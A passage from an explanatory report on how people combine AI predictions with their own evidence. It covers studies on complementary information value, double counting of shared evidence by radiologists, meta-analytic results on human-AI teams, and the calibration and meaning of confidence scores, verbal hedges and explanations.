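Guo and colleagues tested whether complementary value predicts how much an AI helps people. They had 421 people in the United States guess the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses alone and then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's estimates. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altering their scales.

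One AI model used all six features, with some noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. The models' average errors were almost the same, at 14.30% and 14.51% of the price. But the six-feature model's estimated complementary value, measured in percentage error, was 4.61 points, more than twice the other model's 2.00.

Participants saw one of three displays. The first showed only the AI's estimate. The second added a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the estimate. The scores came from SHAP, a common method that measures how much the estimate changes when a feature becomes available, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. For one house, SHAP showed that having no fireplace lowered the estimate by $13,300.

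The third display added highlights from the researchers' own method, ILIV-SHAP. This method divides the prediction's complementary value among the features, whereas SHAP divides the prediction itself. Complementary value is how much an ideal decision-maker who already had people's guesses would gain from the prediction. A feature can therefore change the estimated price a lot and still get a low score if people already take it into account. For the house with no fireplace, the display listed Feature Y first, although it had lowered the estimate by only $6,200.

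The researchers calculated these scores from guesses they had collected earlier from other people. The highlights therefore show what people generally miss, and a participant who knew more would have seen the same ones.

Here is how much participants' errors fell, in percentage points of the house price, after they saw the AI's estimates:

| | Estimate only | With SHAP | With SHAP and highlights |
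|---|---|---|---|
| Six-feature model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-feature model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

Across all displays, errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 points with the four-feature model, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the model with less complementary value did slightly better. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people benefit from complementary information just because the estimate contains it.

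The highlights helped people who used the six-feature model, reducing their errors by about one point more than either of the other displays. Both differences were significant, but one point is only $2,000 on a $200,000 house. With the four-feature model, the highlights seem to have done harm. They could only mark features that participants already understood, and may have led participants to overweight them, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

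Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, because they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves. They also looked at an existing dataset of 1,088 people who used AI advice on four tasks, including recognising sarcasm. People improved most on the task with the highest complementary value. But they improved less on a task about census data than on one about cities, even though the complementary value was higher for the census task. The improvements were only 12% to 37% as large as the complementary value.

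### Information that people lose

The same method can show how much information remains in people's decisions after they have seen an AI's output. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes (videos faked with AI). Participants gave the percentage chance that each video was fake, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer.

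The researchers defined the total available value as everything an ideal decision-maker could gain from the AI's predictions, people's answers and seven hand-labelled features of the videos, such as blur or a flickering face. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of this value. People's answers provided about 15% before they saw the AI's predictions and about 30% afterwards.

These figures measure not the accuracy of the answers but what an ideal decision-maker could recover from them after correcting for any consistent habit, such as overconfidence. Even after that correction, the answers people gave with the AI's help were worth less than half as much as the predictions they had just seen. An organisation that kept only the final answers would have lost most of what the AI contributed.

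The analysis also shows which features people failed to use. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's answers than to the AI's predictions, so the AI was already making better use of the flicker. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the analysis, found that of the seven features, this one would have improved people's answers the most. Seeing the AI's predictions changed this only slightly. People could move towards the AI's prediction without learning to look for the flicker, and they would then be no better at spotting the next fake without the AI.

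The seven yes-or-no labels leave out most of what is in a video, so the true total is probably higher and each of the three shares is probably lower. The participants were not experts, and people who examine videos for a living might have noticed the flicker.

### What an explanation can add

An explanation is a signal too, so the same method can price it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reader who already sees the model's inputs and its prediction:

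R(inputs, prediction and explanation) = R(inputs and prediction)

The proof works because a program computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. An ideal reader could do the same computation instantly, so they could make the same decisions without the explanation. By the same argument, the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reader who sees all the inputs.

The ideal reader in this proof knows exactly how every possible input relates to the outcome. Nobody can look at a scan and work out the true probability of a bleed in this way. The proof therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless. It shows that when they help, they do so by making up for something that a real reader can't do or doesn't have time to do. The researchers describe three kinds of reader:

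- Some readers take in only a blurred version of the inputs, like a radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow. An explanation can help if it is easier to interpret than the inputs themselves.
- Others understand the evidence but choose badly, perhaps because they are rushed. An explanation can help them judge whether the prediction is right, for example by showing that it rests on features they know to be irrelevant.
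- A reader who knows nothing about how the inputs or the predictions relate to the outcome can't judge an explanation either. They need to be told something directly about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The result also does not apply to information missing from the inputs the reader can see. If a hiring tool scores an applicant using a reference letter the recruiter never received, showing the recruiter a passage from the letter gives them new evidence.

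The researchers suggest measuring two things before testing an explanation on people: how well people do without it and how much of the available information they leave unused. They tried this on two earlier studies. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and their own answers captured about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting the words that most affected the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

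This pattern fits the theory, but one result from the hotel study fits less well. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, and the margin of error overlaps with that for the real highlights. Some of the benefit of highlighting may have come from making people read more carefully. The researchers also analysed both studies after the results were known, so the method is still untested as a way to predict which explanations will work. A later section covers other trials of explanations.

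### Differences in information and in capability

An AI can have information that a person lacks, or it can make better use of the information they both have. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call the first *information asymmetry* and the second *capability asymmetry*. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient has information that an image-reading AI lacks, while the AI may detect a tiny change in brightness that the radiologist can't see on the same scan.

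Complementary value counts everything that could have improved the person's decisions, without separating what they never saw from what they saw and failed to use. The flickering face was on everyone's screen, so people failed to use it because they lacked the capability. The two problems need different remedies, as they did for the radiologist who missed the bleed.

Hemmer and colleagues give an example of 25 cases in which an AI alone gets 13 wrong, a person alone gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on only 5. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would make 5 errors instead of the AI's 13. Sometimes the person and the AI can together solve a case that neither could solve alone. Suppose a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI finds no cancer, when the tumour is benign. Both are wrong, but the radiologist may reach the right diagnosis after seeing which part of the scan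 the AI relied on.

In the example, the pair makes 9 errors. The person's judgement corrects three of the AI's errors, and the two together solve three more cases that neither could solve alone. But they also get two cases wrong that the AI alone had right. The net gain is four cases, or 31% of the 13 errors they could have removed.

Hemmer and colleagues then ran an experiment on each kind of difference. In one, people who estimated house prices could see a photograph that the AI could not. In the other, people and AI models classified the same images but had different strengths. In both, people and AI together did better than either alone.

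People may need help to use information that the AI lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) found that prompting people to consider information a model lacked changed how they combined its output with their own knowledge. But it affected their performance in more complicated ways than the researchers had expected.

A very accurate AI can also make people less likely to contribute what they know. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this the "dominance trap". Across the seven clinical case studies it analyzed, clinicians corrected fewer of the AI's errors when the AI was much better than they were.

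### What the estimates require

To estimate complementary value, an organisation needs to know how past cases turned out, but it often learns this for only some of them. A doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient had the disease, and an employer doesn't see how rejected applicants would have performed. If the known cases differ from the unknown ones, the estimate may be wrong for the cases that matter most. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that nobody can measure whether a person and an AI complement each other while they are still making the decisions.

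The organisation also needs records of what people decided before they saw the signal. Many workplaces keep only the final decision, which already reflects the AI's advice. The earlier decisions must also vary to reveal what people know. An overseer who approves every output leaves a record that contains no information, so R(D) is the same as R(no signal). Any useful signal would then appear new to the overseer, including facts they knew but did not act on.

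Even a good estimate of a signal's value is an upper limit, because it measures how much the signal would improve decisions if people used it perfectly. The actual gain can be much smaller, or even negative if people misuse the signal. A low estimate is therefore more conclusive than a high one. If an ideal decision-maker would gain almost nothing from adding a particular score to what overseers already use, an organisation has little reason to expect the new information in the score to help them. If the estimate is high, the organisation still has to test the score on the people who will use it.

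## How overseers combine an output with their own evidence

How much of an output's complementary value a person actually gains depends on how they combine the output with what they already know. Amin and colleagues express this as an identity:

gain from the AI's help = value of the new information − loss from misuse

The gain is how much the person's expected loss falls once they see the output. Loss measures how bad a decision is, for example by the squared distance between an estimate and the truth. The value of the new information, or complementary value, is how much expected loss would fall for an ideal reasoner who knows how reliable the person and the AI are and when they tend to make the same mistakes. This value is never negative, because an ideal reasoner can ignore the output.

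The loss from misusing an AI's output is the average distance between the decision the person makes with the output and the decision an ideal reasoner would make from the same evidence. When this loss is larger than the value of the new information in the output, the person would have done better without the AI.

The identity assumes that a person working alone makes the best possible use of their own evidence. Real people don't, so an AI that tells them nothing new may still help by correcting a slip or a bad habit, a benefit the identity leaves out.

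### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse an output by ignoring it, trusting it blindly or misreading it. Amin and colleagues focus on *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they share some of their evidence.

Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and a shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. The doctor sees the shadow, and the odds of disease rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. An AI then flags the same shadow. If the doctor treats the flag as a separate finding and multiplies the odds by four again, the odds become 16:9, or 64%. The doctor may then start treatment, even though the flag added no new evidence.

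The model includes a large pool of small cues. The person has seen some and the AI has used some, and each averages their cues into an estimate. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If an AI uses ten cues and a doctor has already seen seven of them, the overlap is 0.7, however many other cues the doctor has.

A doctor who doesn't account for this overlap weights the two estimates as if they were independent. The seven shared cues are part of both estimates, so they count twice, while the AI's three new cues and the doctor's remaining cues count once. Any error in the shared cues therefore has too much influence on the result. The doctor is also too confident, because they think they have more evidence than they do.

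Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between an AI's evidence and a person's depends mainly on the field of work and changes little as AI improves. If an AI draws its cues at random from everything it can access, a better version uses more cues, but the person already knows roughly the same share of them. The overlap can change if the AI gets a new kind of data, such as blood tests as well as images, or if people start to look at different things. The assumption that cues are drawn at random is strong, since developers may well improve a model by adding the evidence that experts use. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work.

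### A worked example

Suppose a doctor has to estimate how much blood a patient has lost. The *precision* of a piece of evidence is one divided by the variance of its error, so more precise evidence tends to be closer to the truth. The precisions of independent pieces of evidence add. Say the doctor's general knowledge of patients (the prior) has a precision of 1, the doctor's own evidence has a precision of 4, and the AI's evidence has a precision of 2.

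The doctor alone has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200. The AI alone would have a larger error of 1/(1 + 2) = 0.333.

A doctor who sees the AI's estimate and neglects the overlap believes the total precision is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. Their actual error is

1/7 + (2 × overlap × 2)/7²

If the sources were independent, the error would be 1/7. The rest is the penalty for overlap, and counting the cues shows where it comes from. At an overlap of 0.9, the AI's precision of 2 consists of 1.8 from shared cues and 0.2 from new ones. The doctor has another 2.2 from cues that the AI lacks. Because the errors are squared, a cue that counts twice contributes four times as much as it would if it counted once:

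(1 + 2.2 + 4 × 1.8 + 0.2)/49 = 0.216

| Overlap | Error with correlation neglect | Error of an ideal reasoner | Value of the new information | Loss from misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.179 | 0.0205 | 0.0042 |
| 0.7 | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.199 | 0.0013 | 0.0177 |

At an overlap of 0.5, the AI reduces the doctor's error from 0.200 to 0.184. At 0.7 the AI leaves the error unchanged, and at 0.9 the AI increases it. More overlap leaves the doctor less to gain from the AI and more evidence to count twice. The AI's estimate is equally accurate in all three rows, so a hospital that tested only the AI would see no difference between them.

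### When the AI helps, harms or does better alone

Whether help from the AI is worthwhile depends on both the overlap and the AI's precision. For the same doctor, the model's formulas give these ranges:

| Overlap | Doctor alone is best | Doctor with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | AI precision up to 6.2 | above 6.2 |
| 0.7 | AI precision up to 2 | from 2 to 4.8 | above 4.8 |
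| 0.9 | AI precision up to 4 | never | above 4 |

When the overlap is low (one half or less), even a weak AI helps, because it adds at least as much new evidence as it repeats. In the middle range, a weak AI does harm, a stronger one helps, and a still stronger one does better alone. When the overlap is high, pairing the doctor with the AI is never the best choice. The hospital does best with the doctor alone until the AI becomes more precise than the doctor, and with the AI alone after that.

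High overlap starts at 0.9 for this doctor, but the boundary depends on the doctor's expertise. For a doctor whose own evidence has a precision of only 1, high overlap starts at 0.75.

Amin and colleagues conclude that, as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps double counting. This holds only if the AI has access to enough evidence. Suppose the overlap is 0.5, and half of the doctor's evidence comes from sources the AI can't access, such as a conversation with the patient. The doctor's other evidence has a precision of 2 and makes up half of the evidence the AI can access, so the AI's precision can never exceed 4. That is well below 6.2, so the doctor with the AI will always do better than the AI alone, however good the AI becomes.

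In this model, an ideal reasoner who sees the AI's output never does worse than the AI alone. The only reason to remove the person is therefore that people misuse the output, and anything that reduces this misuse weakens that reason.

### How radiologists used AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, first version 2023, latest version August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether experts make these mistakes. They asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients, drawn from a set of 324. In some conditions the radiologists also saw an AI's probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

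Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI. One group of 33 read every case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it.

Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each reading with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The conclusions also held when the researchers set the standard for comparison in several other ways.

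The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

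Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. Predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was there less accurate. An ideal reasoner would not lose accuracy in any of these groups, because they could ignore a prediction that added nothing.

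### Underweighting and double counting together

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own evidence and to the AI's. An ideal reasoner would remove from the AI's evidence whatever they already knew, then give both a weight of 1. In the model that fitted best, radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's 0.26, and treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Models in which radiologists accounted for the overlap between the two fitted significantly worse.

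Radiologists paid too little attention to the AI and still counted some of its evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 20%, and the AI puts it at 30% from the same image. Someone who treats these estimates as independent sees two separate reasons to think the chance is above 10% and arrives at 49%, higher than either estimate. If both estimates were based on the same faint shadow, the right answer is probably much closer to 20% or 30%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would report about 30%.

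Double counting can move people in the wrong direction. A radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 50% and then sees an AI estimate of 30% for the same image should usually become less suspicious. But 30% is still above the base rate of 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence becomes more suspicious, and reaches 79% if they give it full weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that ignoring the shared evidence would shift the radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from the correct adjustment in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, radiologists were less accurate with the AI than without it.

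This explains why uncertain predictions did the most harm. For a rare abnormality, a prediction of 30% is a reason for suspicion even though it looks uncertain, and the radiologist has often already taken that reason into account.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI's information can't by itself make a person worse off. The person wastes some of the information, but any change they make is in the right direction and doesn't go too far. The harm in the study's data must therefore have another cause, and double counting fits the pattern.

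Underweighting may even protect people who double count. Neither paper includes this calculation, but it can be done with the model from the worked example. Suppose the doctor double counts and gives the AI only three tenths of the weight its precision warrants, close to the ratio of the radiologists' two weights.

| Overlap | Error at full weight | Error at three tenths of the weight |
|---|---|---|
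| 0 | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 0.9 | 0.216 | 0.200 |

When the doctor and the AI share most of their evidence, the doctor's caution removes almost all of the harm from counting that evidence twice. At an overlap of 0.5, caution makes the doctor's decisions hardly any worse, and it makes them much worse only when most of the AI's evidence is new to the doctor. A hospital that persuades its doctors to trust an AI more, without teaching them to allow for shared evidence, could therefore make their decisions worse.

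### Does this describe people in general?

The radiologists gave probabilities on a slider instead of writing reports, and the AI was an academic model from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister their analysis of the weights. The weights are also averages across radiologists who differed widely, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) give a reason to doubt the form of Agarwal and colleagues' model. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) They showed 377 people in the United States photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. Models of that form predict the largest changes among people who start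 out unsure, but participants changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a firm belief. Two other models fitted the averages better.

The results also fit poorly with simple double counting. Someone who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation should become more confident whenever it agrees. But participants who already put the chance of "over 21" above about 62% did not change their estimates on average when the AI also chose "over 21". This pattern was clear in the averages, but fewer than half of the participants showed it clearly as individuals.

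The two experiments may have had different results because participants saw different kinds of AI output. Radiologists saw a probability, which can be higher or lower than expected, whereas the participants judging faces saw only a verdict. Someone who already thinks a person is over 21 may feel that a verdict of "over 21" leaves nothing to correct. If so, the way the AI presents its output affects whether people double count. But the experiments also involved different people and tasks, so we can't tell whether the type of output caused the difference.

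People's use of an AI also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all. Higher agreement could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too crude a measure to tell these explanations apart.

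### Results across many experiments

If people often misuse AI advice, a person working with an AI should frequently do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

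They report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Same comparison, creation tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |
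| Same comparison, people better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, AI better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people therefore did better with AI help than without it, but the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better one alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it may have done better, but only 34 of the results came from such tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

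The difference by relative skill is larger. The combination beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, and together they reached 69%.

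This is bad news for oversight of strong systems, because someone overseeing an AI that is better than them at the task is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. But the right benchmark depends on whether an organisation is free to let the AI work alone. If it is, it should compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI. If it has to keep a person involved for legal, ethical or safety reasons, the comparison with unaided people is more relevant. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, and an overseer who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy may still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would do serious harm.

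The results varied greatly between experiments, and much of the variation is unexplained. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. The experiments also predate the much stronger AI systems of the past three years. If the split by relative skill still holds, the combination will now do worse than the AI alone on more tasks than it did then.

The meta-analysis can't show whether double counting caused the losses. People also do worse than a better-performing AI when they ignore its good advice or override it at random. Telling these causes apart requires data like those of Agarwal and colleagues, which show what the same person thought with and without the AI.

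### Reducing double counting

The obvious remedy is to tell overseers what evidence the system used. For example, a display could state that a score is based only on the chest X-ray, not on the patient's notes or blood tests. The overseer would then know that the score is a second reading of an image they have already examined, and that it is up to them to take the notes and blood tests into account.

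The evidence suggests such a statement is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output, and made them pass a comprehension test. The best-fitting model was still one in which radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence. Every participant received the same instructions, so the study could not show whether double counting would have been worse without them. Radiologists also learned only which image the AI had used, not which part of it had raised or lowered the probability.

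General information about the system may also do little to change how people combine its output with their own evidence. Kovach and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of their participants how the AI had been trained, how accurate it was, and how often it gave each recommendation for people over and under 21. These participants followed the same pattern in revising their beliefs as those who were not told.

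Amin and colleagues suggest separating the new part of the AI's information from the part the person already has. In their model, this prevents double counting, and it also helps people who wouldn't double count, because they can't tell from the AI's final estimate alone exactly which part of it is new, even if they know the overlap. In the worked example, at an overlap of 0.9, the doctor's error would be 1/(1 + 4 + 0.2) = 0.192 if they saw the AI's new cues separately. An ideal reasoner who saw only the final estimate would have an error of 0.199, and the doctor who double counts has an error of 0.216.

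The experiment by Guo and colleagues on house prices comes close to testing this idea, because its highlights marked the features that people generally failed to use. But the researchers measured only how far people's errors fell, so the highlights may have helped by making people notice a neglected feature rather than by reducing double counting. A direct test would randomly vary whether people are told which evidence they share with the AI, and measure whether those who are told move less towards estimates that repeat what they already know.

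Developers could also reduce the overlap by training an AI to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues propose. This requires the same records of people's unaided decisions that developers need to estimate complementary value.

Training overseers is another option, and understanding their own abilities may matter as much as understanding the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists gained more from AI when their beliefs about their own accuracy were closer to the truth. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching radiologists how accurate they are would help them.

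An organisation can also avoid asking people to combine the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI. In the best division, most cases went to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, because radiologists with the AI were no faster and rarely more accurate than the better of those two options. When the AI was confident, it was usually best to use its prediction unchanged, and when it was uncertain, the radiologist usually did better without seeing its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI.

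A serious drawback of this division is that nobody reviews the cases the AI decides alone, so a confident error goes uncorrected unless someone finds it later.

Software could instead combine the two judgements. The radiologist would give a probability without seeing the AI's, and a formula fitted to past cases would combine them, allowing for the overlap. This is how Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a combination could outperform 86% of the radiologists. But people might change what they report once they know a formula will adjust it. A radiologist who thinks the probability is 60% but expects the software to lower it could enter 90%, and the formula would then no longer be suited to the judgements being entered.

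## Confidence scores, explanations and sources

Most interfaces leave overseers to combine an output with their own evidence, and show a confidence score, an explanation, or sources alongside the output to help. Any of these can help an overseer catch errors, but only if it looks different for wrong outputs than for right ones, or gives the overseer a way to check the output.

### What a confidence score means

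A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. A program that sorts scans into "bleed" and "no bleed" computes a probability for each answer, and the interface can show the higher one. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, so developers can read off the probability it gives to each letter in a multiple-choice question. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true". Chat interfaces usually don't show these probabilities.

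An overseer can't check a score against a single case, because a score of 90% is compatible with a wrong answer. *Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, shows only over many cases. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts outputs into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. Suppose a tool gives 60 outputs an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right, and gives another 40 an average of 65% and gets 60% right:

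0.6 × |0.95 − 0.85| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08

A tool that is right 80% of the time and gives every output a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero, but an overseer can't use its scores to tell which 20% of the outputs are wrong.

A good average can also hide overconfident errors. Suppose the head-scan tool reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 scans and is right on 900 of them. It gets 760 of the 800 ordinary scans right (95%), but only 140 of the 200 scans of patients who recently had brain surgery (70%). The score is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 scans, yet 30% of the post-operative results are wrong despite the reported 90% confidence. Developers can measure calibration separately for such a group only if they think to check it.

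Developers can also correct scores after training. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a classifier that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. Its raw scores were poorly calibrated, so they adjusted them using reviews they had set aside. On the 50 book reviews in their experiment, the classifier made eight errors. Seven were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence scores, so an overseer with time to read half the reviews should read those. The overseer would not see the eighth error, because its confidence score was higher.

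### Numbers and verbal hedges

Language models often express confidence in words. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed people trivia answers that began with different phrases and recorded how often they relied on the answer instead of looking it up. A selection of the results:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
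| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People clearly distinguish strong doubt from certainty. But how often they relied on an answer differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which mean almost the same thing. Some of that gap may be chance, since every reported percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase.

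Anyone with enough past cases can test the calibration of a numerical confidence score. To test a hedge such as "I'm fairly sure", someone first has to decide how often answers that begin that way should be right. But people can misread numbers too, as the radiologists did with intermediate probabilities.

A general warning is the weakest kind of hedge because it appears with every output, so it can't help people tell wrong outputs from right ones. It is also doubtful that it makes people more cautious overall. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

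### What readers infer from an answer

When an answer comes without a confidence score, readers have to judge its reliability from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Its experiments, with 301 participants, compared each model's internal confidence with people's estimates of the chance that its answer was right. Participants saw the question and the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

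The researchers describe two gaps, one of which is the *calibration gap*, the difference between the calibration error of people's estimates and that of the model's own confidence. People's error was much larger than the model's, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models.

The *discrimination gap* concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

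| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, these figures convert to a sensitivity (d', from the first section) of about 1 for the models' own confidence and about 0.3 for people's estimates. The models' confidence contained information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

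In further experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers and readier to accept them, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations, typically about 100 words, and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could easily be due to chance.

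The overestimation may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the models' confidence would be spread fairly evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the models to do as well as they usually do would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, though, because AUC does not depend on how optimistic people are overall.

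Both gaps narrowed when the researchers kept only the responses whose wording fit the model's confidence, for example "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not get more accurate. They could now tell which of the model's answers were doubtful but did not know enough to replace them. Without this selection, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An overseer who can send doubtful cases to someone better qualified would gain more from knowing which answers are doubtful.

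### Four kinds of explanation

*Feature attributions*, such as the SHAP scores for house prices, work for text too. The simplest way to compute one is to remove a word and measure how the model's output changes. If deleting "terrible" from a film review raises the probability of "positive" from 10% to 45%, the word gets a score of −35 points. LIME, a common method, makes many copies of the review with random words missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from which words are present. The formula's weights become the scores, and the interface highlights the words with the largest scores.

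An attribution is a claim about what influenced the model. The overseer can use it to check whether the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark outside the lung on a chest scan. Scores for single words don't capture relations between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it appears in both the claim and the evidence, but highlighting the name doesn't show that the match mattered.

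*Similar examples* are past cases that the model treats as close to the present one, shown with their known outcomes. An overseer can check whether they differ from the present case in ways that matter. If the five most similar scans all come from patients without surgical scars, a radiologist has reason to doubt the result for a patient who has a scar.

A *counterfactual* is a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "with an income £2,000 higher, the system would have approved this loan." A program finds it by searching for the smallest change that would turn the refusal into an approval. The overseer can then judge whether that change should matter. If a different postcode would have been enough, something is probably wrong with the system, though the refusal might still be right on other grounds.

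A *written rationale* is an argument for the answer in ordinary language. Language models produce one with almost any answer, and a reader can separately check any facts and steps it contains. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which a later section covers for agents.

Most trials of these forms have tested attributions, and there is little evidence on similar examples. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier fact-checking studies in which examples and attributions did little to help people judge claims, and could lead them to follow the AI even when it was demonstrably wrong. The survey of 29 decision tasks discussed below included no counterfactual explanations.

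### Explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

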